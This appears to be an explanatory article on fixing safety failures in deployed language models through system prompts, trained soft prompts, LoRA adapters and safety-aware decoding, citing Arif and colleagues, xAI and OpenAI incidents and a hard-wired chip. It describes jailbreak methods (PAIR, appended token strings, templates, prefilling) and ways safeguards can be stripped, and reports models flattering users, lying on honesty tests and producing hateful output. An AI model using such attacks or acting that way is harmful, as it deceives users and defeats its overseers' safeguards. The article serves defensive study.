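# Patching safety failures when only part of a deployed model can be changed

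## What can be changed in a deployed model, and what must a safety fix achieve?

A safety patch is a change made to a released language model to stop a specific unsafe behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime. A language model generates text by repeatedly computing which word fragment is likely to come next, given the text so far, and adding one. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, then adjust them with further training so that the model follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones. This adjustment is never complete, and users keep finding harmful requests that a released model answers.

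The thorough fix is full retraining, which here means further training of the existing model in which every weight may change. It takes a lot of computing power and data, followed by a long round of testing. According to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), major releases usually come once or twice a year, so known failures stay in deployed models for months.

A partial fix is a safety patch that leaves most or all of the original weights unchanged. It may be needed because of cost or because the weights can't be changed, either because whoever has to deal with the failure never had them or because they are stored where nobody can overwrite them. Most of the direct evidence on partial fixes comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (trained numbers, nearly all of them weights), which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

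### The path of one request

Suppose a company runs an assistant on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, and a user asks it how to break into a neighbour's house.

Before the model runs, the company's software places a system prompt in front of the user's text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, on how the assistant should behave. Rewriting it is the easiest fix. The same software can also check the user's text and reject the request.

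A tokeniser then cuts the combined text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a look-up table replaces each token with an embedding, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. After this point the model handles only numbers, which don't have to stand for real words. This makes it possible to use a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors that the software places before the user's text while the model's weights stay frozen. Arif and colleagues write it as a matrix P with ℓ rows (its length in tokens) and d columns (the width of the model). The model receives [P; Eₓ], where Eₓ holds the embeddings of the user's text. Their patches have 50 rows, which makes 204,800 trained numbers in Llama-2-7B (also 4,096 numbers wide), or 0.003% of the model.

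The sequence now passes through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weight matrices, moves information between token positions through attention, and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same between requests, but the model recomputes the activations for each request and then discards them. An engineer can therefore make a lasting change by editing the weights or by adding an adapter, a small set of trainable weights that works alongside the frozen model. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds or scales a chosen direction in the activations while the model runs. Prefix tuning, a relative of the soft prompt, inserts trained vectors into the attention computation at every layer.

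After its last layer, the model produces a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, "Sure" might get 0.6 and "I", as the start of "I can't help with that", might get 0.3. The serving software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the input, and runs the model again for the next one. The software can change the probabilities before it picks, for instance by lowering the scores of certain tokens. It can also generate several complete answers and keep the safest. Because each token depends on the ones before it, a fix that changes only the first few words can change the whole reply, but a user who manages to dictate those words may get around the fix.

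Finally, a filter may check the finished answer and block it. The filter is often a separate classifier, so it can work without changes to the model.

### How training produces a patch

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with the answers that the model should have given. Training makes those answers more probable by lowering a loss:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the desired answer, and the sum runs over all positions and all examples. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on the tokens where the model is furthest from the desired answer. The software adjusts each trainable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Full retraining adjusts all the weights. A partial fix can use the same loss but adjusts only the permitted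 numbers, which for Arif and colleagues are the entries of P.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). The common form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L = − log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ), averaged over the pairs

In this formula, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Arif and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the old one. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

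The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. This may be part of why DPO can damage a model's prose. When Arif and colleagues trained soft prompts with DPO alone, safety improved but the text got worse. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the text stayed fluent but safety improved little. They settled on supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

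The adapter that appears most often in this field is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is one of the 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, which holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, one for every 128 in W. Using rank 16 for all seven large matrices in each of the 32 layers gives about 42 million trainable numbers, roughly half a percent of the model. Training normally starts with B at zero, so the patched model begins as an exact copy of the original.

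The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so almost every entry of W′ can differ from the entry it replaces. The rank limits the pattern of the change, which can respond to at most 16 independent features of the layer's input, whereas a mask limits which entries can change. An engineer can add BA to W permanently, or keep it separate and sum Wx and B(Ax) for each input x. Keeping the adapter separate makes it easy to ship, but also equally easy to delete.

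Arif and colleagues report that a LoRA adapter has about 200 times as many parameters as one of their soft prompts. They acknowledge that methods that act inside the model's layers can produce larger gains, but argue that a soft prompt is easier to distribute because it doesn't have to be built into a particular architecture. This advantage is limited because the learned vectors only work with the weights they were trained against, so each model still needs its own patch.

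### Who can reach which part

| Who has to make the fix | What they can change | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who can only send text | Prompts, filters of their own, the choice among several answers | Embeddings, activations and weights |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | All of that, plus the examples on which the provider trains a private version | Usually the training method, the activations and the weights themselves |
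| Someone running open weights | Every part, as far as hardware and budget allow | Copies that other people run |
| A vendor whose copies customers have installed | The next release, and any update that customers agree to load | Copies whose owners do not update |
| The owner of a chip with the model built in | Prompts, filters, and an adapter if the chip has memory for one | The built-in weights |

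Anyone who runs a model with open weights can apply any fix described here, but can also remove it by deleting the adapter or dropping the soft prompt. A patch on an open model therefore protects operators who want it, and their users, but gives little protection against operators who do not. A fine-tuning service raises a similar problem because training examples that customise a model can also weaken its refusals.

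Arif and colleagues have in mind a vendor that has released a model with a known failure and has access to a safer one, perhaps a newer checkpoint or a competitor's model behind an interface. Licensing terms or distribution costs prevent the vendor from sending out the safer model. Instead, the vendor collects the safer model's answers, trains a soft prompt that makes the old model answer more like it, and sends customers only the soft prompt. The training uses only the safer model's text, so the vendor doesn't need its weights. At two bytes per number, the patch for Llama-2-7B takes up about 0.4 megabytes, compared with more than 13 gigabytes for the model.

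### The Taalas HC1: weights that nobody can rewrite

In most of these cases the obstacle is a contract, a budget or an uncooperative customer, but in the HC1 chip it is physical. Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, unveiled the chip in February 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Ordinary AI chips keep the weights in memory and fetch them repeatedly as the model runs, which the HC1 does not need to do. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas co-founder Bajic, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times what the company found for the best competing hardware.

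Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, described the layout in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. The 8 billion weights sit in read-only memory, whose contents the factory fixes when it makes the chip. SRAM, a fast rewritable memory beside it, holds the intermediate results of the current conversation and any adapters. Bajic confirms that the chip supports fine-tuning through LoRA. Taalas keeps the inner workings secret, but the formula W + BA closely matches this division, with W permanently in the circuitry and B and A stored as data that the owner can replace.

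Changing W requires a new chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the design's 100-plus layers differ from one model to the next. According to The Next Platform, these are metal layers, and it takes two months to get from finished weights to working cards. Fixing a safety failure takes longer, because someone must first find the failure, retrain the model and test the result, and then replace the old cards. Kharya told The Next Platform that training a model costs a hundred times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. A data centre can plan for replacements, but for a device that a customer carries, replacement amounts to a product recall.

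The manufacturer of the HC1 could send an adapter to a connected device, because on-chip memory can adjust the effect of the weights. The commentary *AI baked into silicon* notes this use of memory, but also warns that the manufacturer of such a chip cannot push out an update if the model turns out to have a flaw or a dangerous capability, which is too strong for the HC1. A device that never goes online could not receive an adapter this way, and an attacker could use the same rewritable memory to install something that removes safeguards. The commentary judges this attack harder than fine-tuning an open model but possible for a well-resourced actor, and concludes that thorough safety testing has to come before manufacture.

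To fit Llama 3.1 8B on the chip, Taalas quantised the model, rounding its weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit values. Bajic concedes some loss of quality, and *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on evaluation and fine-tuning for the company, describes the effect as clear. The model on the chip therefore differs slightly from the version anyone can download, and an engineer would need to train and test a safety adapter against the rounded version. The launch post gives no safety results for the chip, with or without an adapter.

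The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August 2026 and completed the purchase on 17 November. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, with up to about $1.4 billion of that subject to conditions. Bajic released the HC1 as a beta service and promised a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform in the spring, then a leading-edge model on a second-generation platform, HC2, in the winter. In August SiliconANGLE was still calling the HC1 a test chip and described HC2 as aimed at models of about 20 billion parameters. AMD (2026) has announced that it will build the technology into its range of AI accelerators and combine it with its own graphics processors, but has not named a product or a date. Three days after the purchase closed, LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas*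 (2026) reported that nobody outside AMD yet knew how it would combine Taalas's technology with its own. For now the HC1 is an early and rare example of a hard limit on repair.

### What counts as a good fix

At a minimum, a patch must stop the failure it was made to fix. Its reach is how far it works beyond the examples used to build it. Prompts held back from the training data test reach only weakly, because they resemble the training prompts. Prompts from an independent source test it better. In their work on toxic language, Arif and colleagues held back 10% of RealToxicityPrompts, the collection they trained on, and also tested on a separate dataset called ATTAQ.

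Fragility is how easily the patch can be undone by a new input, later training, compression of the model, or removal. It overlaps with reach, since an unfamiliar prompt can expose a weakness in either, but intent usefully separates the two. An ordinary rewording that gets past the patch shows poor reach, while a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, tests fragility.

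Collateral damage is behaviour that the patch makes worse without aiming at it, from refused recipes to weaker arithmetic.

The size of a change is harder to define, because reasonable measures give different results. One can count the trained numbers, count the original weights that end up different, or measure the distance between the old and new weights. This distance is usually the square root of the summed squares of the weight changes, divided by the same quantity for the original weights. The rank-16 adapter above has 131,072 trained numbers and can alter nearly 17 million weights. A soft prompt alters no weights, so its weight distance is zero however much it changes the answers. Comparing such different fixes requires measuring behaviour, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as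 their probabilities move further apart. A well-targeted patch would show a large divergence from the original model on the prompts it should fix and almost none elsewhere.

Researchers estimate reach and fragility mostly with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that still get an unsafe answer. This rate depends on the test prompts, the human or automated judge, and the number of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, a user who tries it a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, which is why Arif and colleagues drew 25 responses to each prompt in their toxicity tests. Small test sets can also miss failures. A model with no failures in 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The attack success rate also doesn't measure whether the model is still useful, since a model that refuses every prompt gets the best possible score,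 zero.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Test sets usually concentrate on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. These requests are rarer in ordinary use, so the rate does not predict how often the model will refuse real users. It also does not count answers that the model fills with warnings or leaves half finished.

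The standard check of general knowledge is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, in which guessing scores 25%. A drop in the score after patching is a clear warning, but a steady score is weaker evidence that the patch did no damage. Picking one of four letters tests little of what people use models for, and a patch could spoil long answers or extended conversations without changing the score. The cause of a drop can also be unclear, because the score falls whether the patched model has forgotten virology or has begun to refuse questions about it.

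Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Researchers compute it on existing text to see whether a patch has made the model worse at predicting ordinary language, or on the patched model's own output as a rough test of fluency. It doesn't measure whether the text is true or helpful. A stock refusal is fluent and a repeated phrase is highly predictable, so both can score well. Arif and colleagues checked for repetition in their toxicity tests by also measuring how often three-token sequences recurred.

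## How much can a prompt fix?

Rewriting the system prompt is the fastest repair available to a company that runs its own model, because the new text takes effect with the next request. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and urged them on when they were angry or impulsive. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

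The new prompt was therefore a stopgap for a day or two. OpenAI published no figures on how much the prompt reduced flattery, and may have had none, since its release process did not yet test for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised longer-term changes to both training and system prompts.

OpenAI also used a prompt to patch a harmless fault in a later model, GPT-5.5. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward used to train a "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. The habit stayed in the weights, and the post includes a short command that users can run to delete the instruction and bring the habit back. Anyone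 who controls the prompt can remove a safety instruction just as easily.

In other cases the prompt itself caused the failure. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. According to a statement from Grok's account, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the cause was three lines of its instructions, one of which told it not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The team had found the lines by ablation, removing parts of the system to see what changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports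 that xAI paused the replies that evening, removed outdated code, restructured the system and published a new prompt. Deleting a bad instruction removes the cause of such a failure, so the weights don't need repair.

A week later xAI used the prompt to correct the behaviour of a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added lines telling the model to reach its own view and to distrust outside sources about its identity (reproduced in a second post by Willison, 2025). It later appended "even when asked" to the second instruction, presumably because some requests had got past the first wording.

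### What a written instruction achieves

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the system prompt as the company's "primary safeguard" against deception and political bias. xAI also put its refusal policy there, along with a warning about jailbreaks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the instructions against misuse were added in late August 2025, more than a month after Grok 4 entered public use. With the prompt in place, Grok 4 refused almost every harmful request in xAI's tests. It still lied in 43% of cases on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that press a model to contradict beliefs it states elsewhere. xAI reports that the prompt sharply reduced deception but gives no figure for the model without it.

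A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) compared a smaller, cheaper model with and without added prompt instructions to answer factual questions truthfully and to remind users of the truth if they asked for something false. With the instructions, dishonesty on MASK fell from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned before answering, but only from 63% to 54% when it answered directly. A model that reasons can apply an instruction step by step before answering, and xAI had noticed that Grok 4's reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly. Even with the instructions, the version without reasoning missed xAI's deployment criterion of a dishonesty rate below 50%. xAI left the instructions out of its deployed prompt and recommended that developers add them where truthfulness mattered.

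The near-perfect refusal scores are weaker evidence than they appear because an error limited the tests to English prompts, as xAI disclosed in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With the error corrected and six languages tested, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without it. It is therefore unknown how well Grok 4's written policy worked in languages other than English.

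With Grok 4.1, xAI began training for honesty instead of relying on an instruction. The new model lied in 49% of MASK cases with reasoning and 46% without, slightly more than Grok 4. This is not a fair comparison of prompting and training, because the two models differ in other ways and xAI gives no score for Grok 4.1 before the honesty training. Still, moving the fix from the prompt into the weights did not by itself produce a more honest model.

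A written fix also depends on how closely the model follows its system prompt, but following it more closely can also make harmful instructions more effective. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's improved ability to follow system prompts made it more vulnerable to ones that encourage misuse. With such prompts, it cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. In ordinary chat scenarios, it was safer than both.

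Even a modest instruction can unintentionally make a model perform worse. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy by adding a line to its prompt. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but after users complained, the company ran more evaluations and found that the line lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% on one of them. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after release and now tests every change to that prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Safety instructions need the same testing, even though they are quick to write.

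### Learning the prompt instead of writing it

A written instruction can only use words, and people have to find the right ones by trial and error. Arif and colleagues' soft prompt has neither limit, because training adjusts its 50 vectors directly. Before training, the vectors are copies of the embeddings of a short instruction such as "Generate safe responses". This starting point matters a great deal for toxic language. The patched Llama-2-7B avoided it on 82% of test prompts when the vectors started from words, but on only 34% when they started from random values.

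The aim is to make the old model, with the patch in front of the user's text, behave like a safer reference model:

P* = argmin_P E_{x∼D} [ KL( π_ref(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | [P; x]) ) ]

P is the matrix of 50 vectors, and P* is the value of P that minimizes the expression after "argmin". E is the average over prompts x from a collection D. The reference model's next-token probabilities are π_ref(· | x), where the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. The old model's probabilities given the patch and the prompt are π_old(· | [P; x]). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions.

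The order of the two models in the KL divergence determines which mistakes it penalizes most. Suppose the reference model begins its answer with "I" (as in "I can't") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time, while the old model does the reverse. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. The penalty comes from the first term, which is large because the old model rarely begins the refusal that the reference model usually gives. Training reduces the penalty by changing P so that the old model gives "I" a higher probability.

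Computing this divergence requires the reference model's probabilities, but a commercial interface may return only text. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the objective in two stages. The only part of the divergence that depends on P is the old model's average loss on text drawn from the reference model, so imitating the reference model's answers pushes P in roughly the right direction. In the first stage, the reference model answers each training prompt by choosing its most probable token at every step, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts P to make that answer more likely. This doesn't capture how the reference model spreads probability over the alternatives.

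The second stage is DPO. For each prompt, the preferred answer comes from the reference model and the rejected one from the old model. After the first stage, the patched model distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones with only chance accuracy, about 50%. Its accuracy rose only during DPO, which suggests that imitation had taught it to write like the reference model without teaching it which answers to avoid.

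Since the reference model also makes mistakes, the training pairs pass through two filters:

|S(y⁻) − S(y⁺)| > τ_margin  and  S(y⁺) < τ_winner

S is a risk score, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. τ_margin is the minimum gap between the two scores, and τ_winner is the highest score the preferred answer may have. For toxicity, S comes from Perspective, an automated classifier that scores text from 0 to 1, with τ_margin set to 0.3 and τ_winner to 0.5. A pair scoring 0.9 and 0.7 fails both thresholds. Without τ_winner, the patch could learn to prefer a slightly less abusive answer to a very abusive one. For harmful requests, the classifier LlamaGuard-3 must classify the preferred answer as safe and the rejected one as unsafe.

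The toxicity patch for Llama-2-7B took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 24,576 preference pairs and roughly 96 hours to make the reference model. The patch saves data and time only for someone who already has a safer model to imitate. That model can come from another family. A patch for Llama-2-7B trained on answers from Llama-3 worked better than one trained on answers from a detoxified Llama-2.

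### What the learned prompt fixed

Arif and colleagues tested three failures, with a separate patch for each. All figures in this table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Failure and model | No fix | Written instruction | Soft prompt | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language, Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Toxic language, Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
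| Toxic language, Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Gendered words, Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Gendered words, Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gendered words, Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

The soft prompt outperformed the written instruction every time, but the instruction was weak. For toxicity, it was only "Generate safe responses." The two Llama models in that test were also pretrained models, which continue a text and have had little or no training in following instructions. A harder test would have compared the soft prompt with a detailed policy on a model trained to obey its system prompt, as in xAI's products. The results show that a trained soft prompt works much better than a crude instruction, but they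 don't establish how it compares with a good one.

The toxicity figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 responses was toxic. On two of the three models, the patch did better than the reference model it imitated, probably because the training pairs used the least toxic of 25 reference answers and DPO then pushed the patched model's answers further from the old model's. The patches also reduced toxicity on the ATTAQ prompts, which were not in their training data. The rate fell from 84.2% to 5.8% for Llama-2-7B, from 80.8% to 17.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 75% to zero for Aya-23-8B.

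The patch's side effects varied by model. MMLU scores fell by only 0.6 and 0.1 points for the two Llama models, but Aya-23-8B's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. Its score on world religions dropped from 76.6% to 65.5%, and on computer security from 66% to 52%. The patch also suppressed toxicity most in Aya-23-8B in that round of tests. Perplexity rose in all three models, and most in Llama-3-8B, from 8.0 to 14.4.

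For gender bias, the table gives the share of generated sentences containing a word such as "he" or "she". A model can therefore score well by avoiding gendered words altogether, even where a pronoun would be correct. A second measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to female and male words as the next token, with zero meaning balance. In the patched Vicuna-13B, gendered words disappeared from the output, but the imbalance in probabilities only fell from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14. The patch changed the model's output much more than its underlying preference. The printed examples suggest that the patch also damaged the writing. The patched Vicuna-7B gave the same description of a sociable, outgoing person when it continued a sentence about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting.

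Arif and colleagues tested harmful requests on three 4-bit models, which they had first made compliant by training them on ordinary instructions. They sent the models 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used LlamaGuard-3 to judge the answers. The patched models gave no unsafe answers. But the patch was trained only on harmful prompts and refusals, so it wasn't taught when to help, and Arif and colleagues report no test of over-refusal. The patched models could therefore have achieved the perfect score by refusing every request. For each of the three models, the patched and reference versions also have the same perplexity to four decimal places. Identical stock refusals would produce that result, although the refusals printed as examples differ slightly in wording.

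### Compared with a LoRA adapter

On Llama-2-7B, Arif and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters with the same toxicity data and the same two stages. They scored the most toxic response to each prompt and averaged the scores over all prompts. The soft prompt, with 0.2 million trained parameters, lowered this average by 69.23%, to 0.24. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters lowered it by 73.08%, to 0.21. A rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million parameters matched the soft prompt's result.

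The soft prompt made the model 2.5% slower, and the rank-16 adapter made it 24% slower. An operator who can merge the adapter into the original weights avoids this slowdown, so the soft prompt's speed advantage matters mainly where the stored weights must not change. The adapter also removed more toxicity at every amount of training data tested. Some of that gap may come from the chosen settings, because a soft prompt of 100 vectors lowered the toxicity score to about 0.14, but used more memory and added more delay.

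### Jailbreaks

Arif and colleagues then attacked the harmful-request patches in three ways, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's answers. The second attack appends tokens chosen to break down the refusal, and the third wraps the request in jailbreak templates shared online. All three attacks succeeded every time against unpatched Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with or without a written instruction, but never against the patched models.

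This is encouraging evidence that the patch learned more than the wording of its training prompts, but the attacks were mild. PAIR had five attempts per request, compared with the twenty in the title of the paper that introduced it, and the token-string attack was simplified. A test of 100 requests could also miss rare successes, and blanket refusal would explain the result just as well. Arif and colleagues list stronger adaptive attacks as an open question.

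### Two patches at once

A vendor that sends out patches like software updates will eventually need to combine them. Arif and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with toxicity as the first failure and gender bias as the second.

Averaging computes the mean of each pair of corresponding numbers in two separately trained patches. Stacking freezes the toxicity patch and trains another 50 vectors behind it, so the model receives 100. Sequential training keeps a single set of 50 vectors and trains it on toxicity, then on bias. With replay, half the examples in the second round come from the first failure, to preserve the patch's effect on it.

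| Patch on Llama-2-7B | Toxic rate | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Bias only | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 60% |
| Stacked, with replay | 83% | 15% |
| Sequential, with replay | 58% | 3% |
| Sequential, without replay | 58% | 9% |

The bias patch appears to fix both failures only because it severely degraded the text. The measure of repeated three-token sequences rose from 0.044 to 0.575, and Arif and colleagues warn against treating the patch's toxicity score as a success.

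Averaging the patches did not help against toxicity, likely because the vectors in a soft prompt work together and the model's response to them is far from linear. Training does not give the tenth vector of one patch the same function as the tenth vector of the other, so their average is a prompt that neither training run tested. Stacking keeps the first patch intact but lost most of the protection, because the new vectors change how the model responds to the old ones. Sequential training gave the best balance. Adding replay to it left the toxic rate at 58%, but improved the bias result and cut perplexity on toxicity prompts from 15.5 to 7.5.

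The baseline in this experiment, the toxicity patch alone, left a rate of 43%, but the main results give 12.5% for the same model with the same number of responses per prompt. The paper does not explain the difference, so comparisons within this table are more reliable than comparisons with the earlier table.

Adding a third failure, unsafe answers to harmful requests, made the results worse. The toxic rate was 85% after sequential training, 93% with stacking and 99% with averaging. Stacking produced safe answers to every harmful request but lost nearly all the earlier protection against toxicity. The averaged patch gave safe answers to only 8% of those requests, compared with 10% for the model with no patch.

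These results contradict the paper's conclusion that "simple concatenation composes specialists into multi-risk patches". Stacking is the closest method to concatenation in the two-patch test, and it had the advantage that the second patch was trained with the first already in place. There is less reason to expect patches trained in isolation and then joined to work together. Customers therefore cannot add these patches one by one as they would software updates. When a second failure appears, the vendor's best tested option is to train the existing patch further on old and new examples together, then measure again whether the first repair still works.

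### Who can train and install it

Whoever trains the patch must be able to run the old model with full access to its weights. Training passes gradients back from the output through every layer of that model to calculate how a small change to each number in P would alter the loss. Arif and colleagues describe the method as needing only black-box access, meaning the ability to send text and read the reply, but this is true only of the reference model.

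Installing the patch is easier, but it still requires access to the model's input after the embedding table, where the 50 vectors are inserted. They can't be entered through a text-only interface because they can't be typed as words. Customers of a hosted model can ask the provider to install a soft prompt, but on their own they can only write instructions.

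## What can be fixed by changing how output is chosen or blocked?

A soft prompt changes a model's input. The software around the model can also repair behaviour without changing the weights, either by changing how it picks each output token or by blocking the answer.

Changing how tokens are chosen can restore a refusal because a successful jailbreak rarely removes refusals from the model's options. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the probabilities that Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produced under GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of tokens to a harmful request. "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, still ranked near the top. A decoding rule, which uses the probabilities to choose a token, can move one of them into first place.

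### Mixing in a safer model's probabilities

SafeDecoding, the method that paper introduced, uses a second model, called the expert, to find out which tokens to raise. The expert has had extra training in refusing. Both models read the same text at each step, and the software gives each candidate token x a score:

P(x) = p(x) + α · [ pₑ(x) − p(x) ]

Here p(x) is the deployed model's probability for the token, pₑ(x) is the expert's, and α sets how far the score moves towards the expert's probability. At α = 0 the expert has no effect, at α = 1 its probabilities replace the deployed model's, and above 1 the score moves past the expert's probabilities.

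Suppose a jailbreak leaves three candidates for the first token, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Deployed model | Expert | Score at α = 0.8 | Score at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.22 | −1.10 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

For "Sure" at α = 0.8, the sum is 0.70 + 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.70) = 0.22. "I" now has the highest score, and the answer will probably continue as a refusal. At α = 3, the value used in SafeDecoding, one score is negative, so the scores are no longer probabilities. Software that always takes the top score still picks "I". Software that picks at random has to convert the scores first, such as with softmax, which gives "Sure" 5%, "I" 63% and "Sorry" 31%. If the user asks for a pancake recipe instead, the two models give mostly similar probabilities, so the difference in brackets is close to zero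 and the rule changes little.

The software goes down both models' rankings until they share at least five tokens, and scores only those. This excludes tokens that only one model ranks highly, but it can also exclude a refusal to which the deployed model assigns a very low probability.

In SafeDecoding, the original method, the expert was as large as the model it guided. To make the expert, Xu, Jiang and colleagues collected the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests and trained a LoRA adapter on them. They mixed the expert's probabilities with the deployed model's for only the first two tokens, then let the deployed model continue alone, so the time per token rose by only 7% for Vicuna-7B and 3% for Llama2-7B. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against undefended Vicuna-7B between 40% and 100% of the time, but none succeeded more than 9% of the time with SafeDecoding. The model's score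 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10.

These success rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so an answer containing one counts as safe whatever follows it. This is a weakness because the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses, about one in eight, though Xu, Jiang and colleagues call such cases rare. GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the answers were also fell sharply, which is better evidence that the method works.

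### Answers that turn harmful later

Correcting the first two tokens of an answer, as SafeDecoding does, doesn't help when the attacker writes the opening. In a prefilling attack, the answer already begins with harmful text and the model only has to continue it. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) tested openings of 10, 20 and 40 harmful tokens. Vicuna-7B continued the harmful text in about two thirds of cases, with or without SafeDecoding.

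One method keeps a small expert model involved throughout the answer. The expert is TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained to stop harmful answers partway through. TinyLlama drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. The software tracks the share of drafted tokens that pass and treats a drop in this share as a warning. While the share is high, the software picks mainly from tokens that both models rank highly. When it drops, the software also considers tokens that only the expert ranks highly, so it can choose a refusal even if the large model gives it a low probability.

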